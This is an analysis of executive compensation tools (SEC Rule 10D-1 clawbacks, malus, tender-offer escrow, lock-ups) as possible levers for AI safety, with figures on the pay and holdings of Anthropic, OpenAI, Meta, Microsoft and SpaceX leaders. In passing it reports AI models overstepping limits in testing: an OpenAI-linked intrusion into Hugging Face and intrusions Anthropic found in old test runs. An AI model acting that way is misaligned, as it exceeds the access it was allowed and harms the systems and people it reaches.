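Rule 10D-1 can apply to a safety lapse only if the lapse has a financial cost and the company misstates that cost in its financial statements. A company can release a dangerous model, break its own safety framework and injure people without making an accounting error. Correcting a false statement about safety testing elsewhere in its annual report isn't an accounting restatement, though investors might sue over the statement.

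Suppose the missing $200 million in the example was compensation that the company owed to customers harmed by one of its models in 2025. Under US accounting rules, a company must record a loss once it is probable and can be reasonably estimated. If managers knew enough in February 2026 to meet that test but left the loss out, the accounts were wrong when the company published them, so it has to restate them and the chief executive owes $2 million. If managers hid the loss on purpose, the SEC could also bring a case under section 304.

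The result is different if the customers' injuries became known only in the autumn of 2026. The 2025 accounts were right on the facts then available, so the company records the loss in 2026 and does not restate the 2025 accounts, and the chief executive keeps her whole 2025 bonus. Her bonus formula reduces the 2026 bonus by $2 million, but if she has left by then, her successor bears that reduction.

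If a model causes a near miss, or harms outsiders whom the company never has to compensate, the company has no cost to record. Hugging Face's decision not to sue OpenAI over the July 2026 intrusion shows how this can happen. The amount an executive loses under Rule 10D-1 therefore depends on the size of the accounting error and has no fixed relation to the harm. The rule discourages executives from hiding the cost of an accident but gives them little reason to prevent one.

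### Wider policies that companies adopt by choice

Rule 10D-1 sets a minimum, and the SEC notes that companies may adopt broader policies. Many boards have given themselves the power to recover pay after misconduct or serious damage to the company's reputation, even without a restatement. Some of these policies also cover time-vested shares, which matters more at a technology company than at one that pays mainly in cash bonuses. The US Justice Department encouraged clawbacks in March 2023 with a three-year pilot scheme, under which a company settling a criminal case could have its fine reduced by the amount it recovered from the employees responsible.

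How useful such a policy would be after a safety lapse depends on its wording. A misconduct clause typically covers fraud, crime and breaches of the company's code of conduct. An executive who pushes a risky model through the company's normal approval process may have done none of these. A clause on reputational harm would apply after a public disaster but probably not after a near miss that few people heard about. Boards also tend to write that they "may" recover pay, whereas Rule 10D-1 uses "will". A board could close the gap in the misconduct clause by naming a serious breach of the safety framework as misconduct, without needing any regulator's permission.

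Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft must each file their recovery policy with their annual report, so investors can check its terms. All three policies must meet the same minimum requirements for restatements, but the listing rules do not require clauses on misconduct, reputational harm or AI safety. The rules do not require unlisted AI companies to adopt or publish a recovery policy.

### The argument that the rule is unlawful

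Trotter, a partner at the law firm Latham & Watkins, argues that the SEC went further than Congress allowed. He objects mainly to the SEC's decision to include small corrections, which accountants call "little r" restatements. A "Big R" restatement corrects an error large enough to matter to investors, and the company must warn them not to rely on the published accounts. A "little r" restatement corrects an error that was too small to matter in any earlier year but would distort the current year's accounts if the company left it alone or corrected it all at once.

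The SEC illustrates this with a company that overstates a liability by $20 a year for five years. No single $20 error is material. But if the company corrects the full $100 in year five, it adds $80 to that year's income that belongs to the previous four, and $80 is material. The company therefore has to revise the earlier years' figures.

Section 954 applies when a company restates its accounts "due to the material noncompliance of the issuer" with a financial reporting requirement. Trotter argues that there was no material noncompliance in the $20 example, because the error in the old accounts was too small to be material and the company fixed it before it could distort the new ones. By his reading of the SEC's calculations, including such cases made the rule more than four times as broad as the one Congress authorised. He also objects that the rule covers some officers who are not executive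 officers.

The SEC considered the objection before it adopted the rule, and replied that the statute does not limit material noncompliance to errors in accounts already published. It said an error large enough to distort the current year's accounts is material too. Trotter's reading of the words is more natural, since a company that corrects an error in time has complied. But the SEC's reading has a practical advantage, because if only a Big R restatement cost executives money, they would have a reason to insist that every error was small.

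Whether Trotter's argument is right matters little for AI safety. A court that accepted it might narrow Rule 10D-1 or strike it down, but section 954 would still require the SEC to have a clawback rule. Congress tied that requirement to accounting restatements in the statute, so the SEC could not turn Rule 10D-1 into a safety rule.

### What the SEC proposed in 2026

The SEC began reviewing its executive pay rules at a roundtable in June 2025. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, called the disclosure rules "a Frankenstein patchwork", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Kicks Off Review of Rules Governing Executive Pay and Perks* (2025). Several panellists described significant difficulties with mandatory clawback, according to Goodwin's *SEC Submits Executive Compensation Disclosure Rulemaking for OIRA Review* (2026). Mayer Brown's *SEC Sends Three Rulemaking Proposals for OIRA Review* (2026) lists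 clawback among the areas the SEC might reconsider.

The proposal that followed on 13 November 2026 concerns what companies must disclose. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) does not list Rule 10D-1 among the rules to be amended, so the duty to recover pay would not change. The proposal would, however, revise the item on how companies report their clawbacks.

Other changes would make it harder for outsiders to see what AI executives stand to lose. Companies now typically publish detailed pay figures for five or more executives. The SEC (2026) would reduce this to two in most cases, the chief executive and the chief financial officer, arguing that their pay usually matters most to investors. At an AI company, the head of research or the executive who approves model releases could drop out of the published tables. Investors then could not tell how much of that person's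 pay was unvested, or whether the board had cut it after a lapse. The SEC would also delete a list of 15 example topics for the section where companies explain their pay decisions. One of these topics is the company's policy on reducing or recovering awards after a restatement.

Companies could still publish more than the minimum. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) says investors may press for figures on other highly paid executives. The SEC is still taking comments, so nothing changes immediately. If it adopts the proposal in 2027, companies with calendar-year accounts could first use the new rules in 2028 and would have to use them from 2029.

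A separate proposal from May 2026 would matter more for newly listed AI companies. *Morrison & Foerster Discuss SEC Proposal Scaling Back Executive Compensation Disclosure* explains that companies of any size would need 60 consecutive months of public reporting before the full disclosure rules applied to them. For at least its first five years as a public company, an AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could therefore give investors the reduced pay disclosure now meant for small and young companies. Rule 10D-1 would still apply to it from the day it listed.

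## What AI executives are paid in and how much could be forfeited

An AI executive's pay and holdings fall into four categories: salary and bonus, unvested awards, vested options, and shares owned outright. Malus and clawback work differently on each.

| Layer | Can malus reach it? | Can clawback reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and bonus | Only a bonus the company has not yet paid | A paid bonus, if the contract or a law allows it; salary normally not |
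| Unvested RSUs and other awards | Yes, if the award terms allow it | Not needed |
| Vested options | No | Yes, if the award terms or a law allow it |
| Shares owned outright | No | Only shares that came from an award with a clawback clause, or that a law covers |

Taking back vested options formally counts as clawback, but if the executive has not yet exercised them, the company can cancel them in its own records almost as easily as it can cancel unvested awards.

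Malus and clawback mostly can't be applied to a founder's original shares. Founders typically get these shares when the company is worth very little, and after a few years they own them outright. A board can put a forfeiture clause in a new award, but it can't add one to shares a founder already owns unless the founder agrees.

### Anthropic's co-founders

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, and its filings make it possible to put numbers on these layers. Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, names seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair. The pay tables cover only these two because Anthropic does not count the other five as executive officers, as Gerut (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*. But the company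 says it pays all seven equally, and it gives identical figures for each co-founder's awards that are about to vest.

Dario Amodei's pay for 2025 came to $17,958,298 (Dina, *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*, 2026). His salary was $654,167. Another $4.0 million was "other compensation", mostly for his protection, which a board could not sensibly withhold as a punishment. The remaining $13.3 million or so was in shares and options. Daniela Amodei received $16.4 million in total, and both salaries rose to $1.4 million in July 2026 (Reuters, *Anthropic’s Amodei made US$18 million last year*, 2026).

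These equity figures are accounting values from the time of the award and are a poor guide to what an executive could lose. Gerut calculates that the 2025 awards would be worth about $330 million to each sibling if Anthropic were valued at $2 trillion. Using the price at which Anthropic sold its shares, the same method gives about $230 million, or 17 times the accounting value.

The 2026 awards were larger. In February Anthropic gave each of the Amodeis about 1.4 million options and 2.4 million RSUs, and in July another 537,000 RSUs. The RSUs vest quarterly over several years, starting after the listing, as long as the holder stays at the company.

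These awards can be compared with the stakes the founders already had, which Lichtenberg (2026) lists as of the end of September in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. They range from 231.8 million shares for Sam McCandlish, the chief architect, to 244.2 million for Tom Brown, the chief compute officer. Dario Amodei has 240.6 million, excluding 4.6 million shares that he can vote but that belong to charitable funds.

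The table values his stake and his 2026 awards both at the offer price of $83 and at $114.44, the price in early trading on 4 December. The offer price comes from Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*, and the trading price from *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), a market report in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻.

| Dario Amodei | Number | At $83 | At $114.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported stake | 240.6 million | $20.0 billion | $27.5 billion |
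| RSUs awarded in 2026 | 2.9 million | $244 million | $336 million |
| Options awarded in 2026 | 1.4 million | Up to $116 million | Up to $160 million |
| 2026 awards as a share of the stake | 1.8% | Up to 1.8% | Up to 1.8% |

The option values are upper limits because he must pay the exercise price to turn options into shares. The percentage hardly changes between the two columns because a higher share price raises the value of both the awards and the stake. Anthropic's success therefore makes the awards worth more in dollars without making them matter more to him.

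### How much of the stake is really unvested

The 1.8 percent figure involves some double counting. Lichtenberg notes that each reported stake already includes 2,185,400 exercisable options and 639,500 RSUs due to vest within 60 days of 30 September. Excluding these, Dario Amodei owned about 237.8 million shares outright.

The 639,500 RSUs appear to be the first part of the 2026 awards. If so, they should have vested by the end of November, leaving about 2.3 million RSUs from those awards unvested. The 2026 options may not be at risk from malus, because the 2.2 million usable options could include all of them. On these assumptions, Anthropic could still cancel 2026 awards to Dario Amodei worth about $191 million at the offer price, or $263 million at the December price. Either amount is about 1 percent of what he owns.

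That figure could be too low, because some of his 2025 awards may also be unvested. Gerut's $330 million valuation implies that the 2025 awards came to about 2.8 million shares and options. If every award from both years were still unvested, the total would be about 7.1 million, or 3 percent of his stake. The true figure is probably between 1 and 3 percent, and the range is similar for the other founders if they received the same awards.

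| Layer | Dario Amodei's position | Value at $83 | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $1.4 million a year | $1.4 million | Neither |
| Unvested RSUs from 2026 | About 2.3 million | $191 million | Malus |
| Usable options | About 2.2 million | Up to $181 million | Clawback |
| RSUs due to vest by late November | 639,500 | $53 million | Clawback |
| Shares owned outright in September | About 237.8 million | $19.7 billion | Mostly neither |

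The tools in the last column would work only if the award terms provided for them. Rule 10D-1, the SEC's mandatory clawback rule, normally does not cover RSUs that depend only on continued employment and a listing. Some of the 237.8 million shares may have come from earlier awards, but a stake this large must date mostly from the company's early years. The founders registered to sell some shares in the offering, so their current stakes may be a little smaller.

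Malus would do little to deter a founder with this mix of holdings. If releasing a model early raised the share price by 5 percent, Dario Amodei's stake would gain about $1 billion at the offer price. If the board were certain to discover a breach of the safety framework and cancel all his remaining 2026 RSUs, he would lose about $200 million and still be $800 million ahead. With a one-in-five chance of discovery, his expected loss would be $40 million. Even on the 3 percent estimate, his gain would exceed the loss from certain forfeiture.

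The founders can lose more in a day of ordinary trading than they could through malus. On 20 November, Anthropic's second day of trading, the shares fell from $97.17 to $88.91, and Dario Amodei's stake lost about $2 billion, roughly ten times the value of his remaining 2026 RSUs. Losing the awards would not weaken the founders' control of the company either, because that control comes from a separate class of share with no economic value.

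A forfeiture clause could still be useful for founders, because a public finding that a chief executive had broken the company's safety rules would hurt for reasons other than money. Companies could also adopt the clause with little difficulty, since founders who could forfeit only 1 percent of what they own are unlikely to leave over it.

### Hired executives

The numbers differ for people who joined later. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, earned $720,250 in 2025. Reuters reports that he received options on 1.4 million shares when the company hired him in 2024. If the 1.4 million already reflects the ten-for-one share split of September 2026, the options are worth up to $116 million at the offer price. Under the four-year vesting schedule common at technology companies, a quarter to a half of them would still be unvested.

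If those options made up most of an executive's wealth, the executive could lose a large part of it through malus. If half of an executive's holdings in the company are unvested, and the chance of discovery after a breach is again one in five, the expected loss is 10 percent of the total, which exceeds the 5 percent gain from an early release. Malus could therefore influence the decision of a finance chief or a head of product, even though the same clause barely affects a founder.

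Microsoft and Alphabet are run by hired chief executives who receive most of their pay in shares. Satya Nadella of Microsoft received $79.1 million for the year to June 2024, including $71.2 million in stock awards. A forfeiture clause could cover much of this pay, because the companies regularly grant new awards that vest over several years. Shares that Nadella, or any long-serving executive, has accumulated from past awards are harder to recover.

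One year's pay can be misleading when a company makes large awards several years apart. Reuters puts Dario Amodei's 2025 pay above that of Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. But in 2022 Alphabet reported $226 million for Pichai, almost all of it stock intended to cover three years. The amount at risk in any year depends on all unvested awards, so an executive with low reported pay that year may still have a lot to forfeit.

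### Chief executives with nothing to cancel

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, is in an even more lopsided position than the Amodeis, with almost all of his wealth in Meta shares that he already owns. As of 2025, he had taken a $1 salary and no new share awards for years. He therefore had no unvested pay to forfeit, so a malus clause in Meta's awards could cover his deputies but would not affect him.

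Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and he received no stake when the company restructured in October 2025. OpenAI's shares are not listed, so it does not have to publish the pay tables that a listed company does. Unless its board has granted him shares since the restructuring, he has no pay in any of the three equity layers, only his salary.

An executive without shares also gains less money from a risky release, so there is less reason to put his pay at risk. He may still want to beat competitors or protect his reputation and position, and forfeiture would not change those motives. To use malus on him, OpenAI's board would first have to grant him an award it could cancel, which would also give him a new financial reason to raise the company's value. Other senior staff at OpenAI do hold equity, and a forfeiture clause in their awards would work as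 it would at other companies.

### Musk's SpaceX awards

Elon Musk holds the largest unvested awards at any of these companies. In the months before SpaceX listed in June 2026, it gave him 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards. A company issues restricted shares up front but takes them back if the holder does not meet the conditions. Both awards depend on SpaceX reaching set market values. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other data centres in space. Gerut estimates that the awards could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion if Musk meets all the goals.

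Malus could in principle cancel all $650 billion of Musk's awards, but an executive who loses an award loses only what the chance of earning it was worth. If Musk had a one-in-twenty chance of earning the full amount, cancellation would cost him about $32.5 billion. That is still more than 100 times what Anthropic could take from Dario Amodei by cancelling his remaining 2026 RSUs. But Musk also owns a very large block of SpaceX shares outright, so the awards are a smaller part of his wealth than their size suggests.

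Market-value targets already work like forfeiture for some disasters. If an accident involving one of xAI's models badly damaged SpaceX's share price, Musk might miss his targets and never receive the shares. Executives in Meta's bonus plan, which has a $9 trillion target, face a similar risk. But these conditions penalise only harm that worries investors. A dangerous release that pleased investors would bring the targets closer, and a long pause for testing might cause an executive to miss a deadline.

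SpaceX's condition about data centres goes further, since orbiting data centres would presumably run AI models. Musk would then be earning shares partly for expanding computing capacity, with no matching condition on how safely the company uses it. Still, his awards show that a board can make vesting depend on a non-financial event. A condition that SpaceX complete its promised safety tests would be much easier to check than one about a colony on Mars.

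### Whether any award depends on safety

None of the reported conditions on these companies' awards concerns AI safety. The Amodeis' RSUs depend on their staying at Anthropic and on the listing. Musk's shares depend on market value and his two projects, and Meta's bonus plan depends on market value. The lack of a safety condition is somewhat surprising at Anthropic, whose charter commits it to developing AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The same could be said of OpenAI, whose stated mission is also to benefit humanity.

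Microsoft has come closest to tying executive pay to AI safety outcomes, but its goals concern cybersecurity. After serious intrusions into its systems, it announced in May 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in meeting security goals. Chief executive Satya Nadella then asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for that year, and he received $5.2 million, about half of what he would otherwise have been paid. His total pay still rose 63 percent because his stock awards grew so much.

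That case shows that a large AI developer can connect pay to a technical kind of safety without waiting for an accounting error. But the cut of roughly $5.5 million came from the smallest part of Nadella's incentive pay and left $71.2 million in stock awards untouched. Microsoft reduced a bonus it had not yet paid, which the Financial Stability Board calls in-year adjustment. It did not cancel older awards or recover any money.

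### The founders' pledge to give away 80 percent

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their personal equity. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that their combined stock was worth about $99 billion at the last private share price of $58.90. Canelakes cites an Associated Press estimate of $112 billion for the pledge at the offer price. At the December price of $114.44, the pledge would be worth about $154 billion, roughly double its value at the private price, although the founders have promised nothing more.

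The prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Musk made a looser promise in October 2026, when he posted on X that he would give every child in America a share of his SpaceX stock.

Money pledged this way is not at risk of forfeiture, even if the founders intend to keep the pledge. Each founder decides whether to give, when, and to whom, whereas under a forfeiture rule someone other than the executive decides how much to take once a trigger occurs. A safety failure does not oblige the founders to give anything sooner, and they could withdraw the pledge as easily after a failure as before one. Even keeping the pledge in full would hardly penalize a founder, who would choose the causes and earn gratitude.

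The pledge might still affect how founders weigh risks. A founder who expects to keep only a fifth of their shares gains less personally from a higher share price. A 5 percent rise would add about $1 billion to the value of Dario Amodei's stake, of which he would keep about $200 million. But founders who care strongly about their chosen causes may want the other $800 million just as much, and could even see a higher share price as a moral reason to press ahead.

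The pledge also does little to strengthen malus. If Dario Amodei gave away 80 percent of his current stake and kept all his new awards, the remaining 2026 RSUs would be nearly 5 percent of what he had left. If he also gave away 80 percent of the awards, the figure would stay at about 1 percent.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is separate from the pledge. The company contributed 846.8 million of its own shares to the fund, about 5 percent of the total. The contribution dilutes all shareholders, including the founders, but the shares are not executive pay, and no executive would lose them after a safety failure.

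Founders could put part of what they have pledged at risk of forfeiture by signing a contract they cannot revoke. For example, Dario Amodei could place a tenth of his stake with an independent third party for five years. If an outside body found a serious breach of Anthropic's safety framework, the shares would go to a charity he had not chosen. Otherwise, he would get them back to give away as he liked. At the offer price, those shares would be worth about $2 billion, ten times as much as his remaining 2026 RSUs. A founder who already plans to give most of the money away would mainly risk losing the right to decide where it goes.

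## Tender offers and lock-ups as points where pay can be held back

Malus does not apply to shares that an executive already owns. But an executive at a private company cannot sell those shares until the company allows it, so the company has another chance to hold money back. A stock market listing offers a similar chance, because insiders usually agree to a lock-up, a period afterwards when they cannot sell.

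### How private shares become cash

Private companies usually forbid holders to transfer shares without the company's consent. Many also keep a right of first refusal, which lets them buy the shares on the terms an outsider has offered. If an employee sells without permission, the company can refuse to recognise the buyer as the owner.

Employees therefore mostly sell through tender offers, in which a company or investors buy shares from employees and other holders at a set price. The company decides when to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell. Under US securities rules, holders get at least 20 business days to decide whether to sell.

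| Offer | Buyer | Size | Company valuation | Main reported limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late 2024 | SoftBank | Up to $1.6 billion | $157 billion | RSUs issued over two years earlier; $10 million each |
| OpenAI, 2025 | SoftBank | $1 billion | $300 billion | Employee shares |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Outside investors | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Shares held for two years; $30 million each |
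| Anthropic, from February 2026 | Outside investors | Less than $6 billion | $350 billion | At least one year of service |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI itself | About $7 billion | $852 billion | Current and former employees |

Fortune (2024) reported the terms of the first offer. Fortune (2025) reported the second and added that OpenAI's investors could not sell in the larger round that followed. That round valued OpenAI at $500 billion (Ghaffary, 2025).

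OpenAI was ready to let staff sell $10.3 billion of stock in October 2025, but staff sold only $6.6 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly closes new $6.6B secondary sale at $500B valuation* (2025). More than 600 people took part, and HODL FM, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the average at about $11 million each. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Reaped $6.6 Billion in Pre-IPO Stock Sale*, the company had tripled the individual limit because outside investors wanted more stock. About 75 people sold the full $30 million each, receiving around $2.25 billion in total, a third of the whole sale.

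Anthropic's offer was open to current and former staff (Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*). It too fell short of what investors wanted to buy, because employees kept shares ahead of the listing (Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*). Waiting was the better financial choice, since the offer price in November valued the company at about $1.1 trillion.

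In August 2026 OpenAI bought employees' shares with its own money, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. When the company is the buyer, it can hold back part of the price by paying it later. When outside investors buy, someone has to hold that part of the money until it is paid out.

### Selling before the risks are known

OpenAI's two-year rule is based on how long someone has held the shares, not on the age of the models that determine what buyers will pay. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and completed its $500 billion tender offer less than two months later. An executive who had received shares in 2022 could sell them at a price that reflected GPT-5, which outsiders had used for only a few weeks. If a four-year clock had started with the model's release, the money would have stayed at risk until August 2029.

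The minimum deferral period for UK bankers is four years, which the PRA based partly on its study of how long bad outcomes take to surface. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, but a deferral of a few weeks is too short to catch failures such as the intrusions that Anthropic found only when it reviewed old test runs.

Selling also ends the executive's exposure to the price of the shares sold, which vesting alone does not. If a scandal later brings down the price, the executive still has the cash from the sale, and the company can recover it only through clawback. The low take-up suggests that most staff at both companies preferred to stay exposed, but that reflects their hopes for the share price and is weak evidence of how safe they thought the models were.

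### Four ways to hold money back

A company could bar its leaders from selling shares while it investigates a serious incident. UK banks already freeze vesting in that situation. OpenAI held its August 2026 tender offer a month after the Hugging Face intrusion. It has not published a list of sellers, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone responsible for the test sold shares. Under a freeze, those people would have had to wait for the findings before selling. The freeze should cover only leaders, because postponing the offer for everyone would give hundreds of employees a reason to keep an incident quiet. Leaders would still have that reason, so someone else needs the power to open the investigation.

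Another possibility is escrow, in which an independent third party holds part of the sale proceeds for some years. The executive has sold the shares but has not received all the money, so recovering the part in escrow is nearly as simple as applying malus.

Companies could also limit the fraction of a holding that a leader may sell. OpenAI's $30 million limit is a fixed sum, so someone with $30 million of stock can sell everything, while someone with $300 million can sell only a tenth. A limit of 10 percent of the remaining shares each year would treat both alike, leaving each with 59 percent of the original shares after five years. Leaders would stay exposed to the share price and so keep a strong interest in raising it, but they would lose nothing from a lapse that harmed only outsiders and didn't lower the price.

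The last option is to require executives to keep some stock after they leave, for example half of it for two years. Otherwise an executive who knows about a hidden problem could resign and sell everything at the next tender offer. But a former executive who wants to warn the public would then risk lowering the value of shares they cannot sell. Escrowed cash avoids this because its value does not depend on the company's reputation.

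All four depend on the company's control over share sales, which is strongest while the company is private. Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft are publicly traded, so their executives can sell vested shares on the open market, subject to insider-trading law and company policy. These companies would have to write holding or escrow terms into new awards, or persuade executives to accept them for existing shares.

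### A $30 million sale with escrow

Suppose the head of product at a private AI company approves a new model and, three months later, sells $30 million of vested shares in a tender offer. Under the offer's terms, 40 percent of each leader's proceeds goes to an escrow agent for four years. The buyer pays her $18 million and the agent $12 million, which the agent keeps in short-term government bonds.

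If she immediately owes 35 percent tax on the whole sale, the bill is $10.5 million. She can pay it from the $18 million and have $7.5 million left. An escrow of 70 percent would leave her with $9 million in cash, which is less than the tax bill, so the agent would have to release some of the money early.

At the end of the four years, she receives the $12 million with interest, unless an independent panel has found her responsible for a serious breach of the company's safety framework. If an investigation is still open on that date, the agent holds the money until the panel decides, for up to one more year.

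The company could instead release the money in four yearly parts of $3 million, as banks may do with bonuses. The choice makes a large difference to how much is left when a late failure comes to light:

| When the breach is discovered | In escrow, yearly release | In escrow, single release | Already paid to her, yearly release | Already paid to her, single release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of year 2 | $9 million | $12 million | $21 million | $18 million |
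| Middle of year 4 | $3 million | $12 million | $27 million | $18 million |
| Middle of year 5 | $0 | $0 | $30 million | $30 million |

A single release suits slow-moving risks better, because yearly release leaves only a quarter of the money in place during the fourth year.

Escrow makes forfeiture easier, but it may still be a weak deterrent. Suppose the head of product held $100 million of stock before the sale, and launching the model without the promised tests raised its value by 5 percent, or $5 million. If there is a one-in-five chance that anyone discovers the breach within four years, her expected loss from a $12 million escrow is $2.4 million. The escrow would have to hold $25 million of her $30 million to offset the gain, and that is hardly practical once she has paid tax. Better detection would help more than a bigger escrow. If the chance of discovery were one in two, a $10 million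 escrow would be enough.

Escrow is useful for founders because it covers shares they already own as well as new awards. Anthropic's seven co-founders each sold 3,378,378 shares in the listing, for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Putting 40 percent of that in escrow would have placed $112 million per founder at risk. They may sell another 29 percent of their shares about six months after the listing. If a founder with 237 million shares sold the full 29 percent at the $83 offer price, the same escrow would hold $2.3 billion of the roughly $5.7 billion in proceeds. That is 12 times the value of Dario Amodei's unvested 2026 RSUs, which are nearly all that malus can apply to.

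A founder who disliked the terms could avoid them by borrowing against the shares instead of selling them. An escrow rule would have to count such loans as sales. It would also need to specify what happens to donated shares, since the co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity.

### The lock-up after Anthropic's listing

A lock-up is a period after a stock market listing in which insiders may not sell their shares. Holders promise this to the banks that run the offering, and often also to the company through a "market standoff" clause in their share agreements. The lock-up is meant to protect the share price, which could fall sharply if insiders who had waited years to sell all did so in the same week. A traditional lock-up ends for everyone at once, often after 180 days, but Anthropic and SpaceX used staged releases.

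The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic had considered longer lock-ups than usual while letting existing holders sell in the offering itself. Anthropic went ahead with the second idea, announcing that selling stockholders would supply 23,648,646 of the 980 million shares, exactly seven times the number each founder sold (Anthropic, 2026).

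Everyone else's shares become available in steps. The dates and most of the share counts below come from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The last figure is an estimate based on the founders' current holdings.

| Date | Release | Shares, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 10 percent of the holdings of staff and of directors and officers who are not founders | 315 million |
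| 15 December | First release for larger holders | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | Further release | 303 million |
| 19 January | Further release | 353 million |
| 2 February | Further release | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | Includes another 35 percent of employees' holdings | 1.7 billion |
| About mid-May | 29 percent of the founders' holdings | About 480 million |

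More shares can be sold after each set of quarterly results, until none are restricted. Caps and other conditions apply to the early dates, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). SpaceX's schedule is similar in scale. Its first release more than doubled the number of shares the public could trade, and another 12.9 billion will become available for sale by mid-2027, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.

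The founders have one of the stricter lock-ups on paper, because they must wait about six months before selling again. But they each took $280 million as it began by selling only about 1.4 percent of what they owned, so nearly all of their wealth still moves with the share price. The lock-up allowed Anthropic's hired officers to sell a tenth of their holdings on the first day, although Novaknown found that none of the company's officers or directors had reported a sale on the market by 26 November.

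### Why a lock-up is not a safety holdback

The releases follow the calendar and the company's financial results. If one of Anthropic's models caused a serious accident on 14 December, larger holders could still begin selling on the 15th. Insider-trading law would bar anyone who knew important nonpublic facts about the accident from selling, but only until the company disclosed those facts. After that, even the person who caused the accident could sell on the next release date.

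Holders keep all of their shares during a lock-up and risk only a fall in the share price. The banks can usually waive the restriction early, since it exists to protect the offering. A safety holdback would have to last for years, block payment after a finding of fault, and leave that finding to someone with no stake in the share price.

Still, the lock-up shows that a company can get people to accept limits on shares they already own. According to MarketWatch, about 15.5 billion Anthropic shares are under such agreements, including shares holders could still get through options, RSUs and convertible notes. Holders agreed because a listing was worth far more to them than the right to sell immediately. A company preparing to list could ask its leaders to accept a safety escrow in the same documents. Anthropic and SpaceX have passed that point and would now need each leader's consent, but OpenAI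 is still weighing a listing and could still do this.

Companies could also put such a term in preset selling plans. In these plans, an employee schedules sales at a time when they have no inside information, and a broker later carries them out. The Standard reports that Anthropic considered making ordinary staff use them. Unless the plan includes a clause that suspends it, the broker could keep selling while the company investigates an accident. The company could require this clause in leaders' plans.

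### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 OpenAI became an example of how a company can misuse power over vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher there, had resigned in April because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. He refused to sign its exit papers, although he expected to lose equity that he estimated at about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

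On 17 May, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that the papers required departing staff to promise not to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and barred them from revealing that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led the team working on the control of future AI systems, left the company that same week. Leike said publicly that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products".

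Sam Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign, adding that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. On 22 May, Piper published documents that cast doubt on his account. In April 2023, Altman had signed the founding papers of the entity that managed staff equity, which gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel that equity or block its sale. Piper also found that the company had given some departing employees only seven days to sign, and had warned one who hesitated that refusing could affect their equity.

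OpenAI then withdrew the terms. That week it told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo kept his. It also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork and released former staff from it, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

The power to block sales of shares was almost as serious as the power to cancel them. A former employee shut out of every tender offer may own shares worth millions but cannot turn them into cash. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had set lower selling limits for some former staff than for current staff, and the company then promised to treat both groups alike. In July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements also discouraged staff from speaking to regulators.

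Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to criticise the company. He said Anthropic was removing these clauses and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. The clauses came with severance pay and did not put equity employees had already earned at risk.

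### Keeping forfeiture from silencing warnings

OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and no case has come to light in which it did. The threat was enough to make people sign and stay quiet. A safety forfeiture rule would give companies a similar power with a more respectable purpose, so it could silence the very people who know that a model is dangerous. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies not to punish criticism about risks by withholding vested financial benefits. Each feature of the OpenAI papers suggests a safeguard:

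| What OpenAI's papers or policies did | What a safety rule should do instead |
|---|---|
| Threatened equity over criticism or refusal to sign | List the triggers, and exclude criticism, reports to regulators and refusal to sign a release |
| Applied to departing staff in general | Apply only to senior people who approve releases or run safety work |
| Put new demands to people as they left, sometimes with a week to decide | Set all terms when the company grants the award or opens the tender offer |
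| Forbade people to mention the agreement | Publish the rule and let anyone discuss it |
| Left the decision to the company being criticised | Give it to people independent of management, who hear the executive and publish reasons |
| Let the company keep former staff out of tender offers | Allow exclusion only during a safety investigation, with a time limit |

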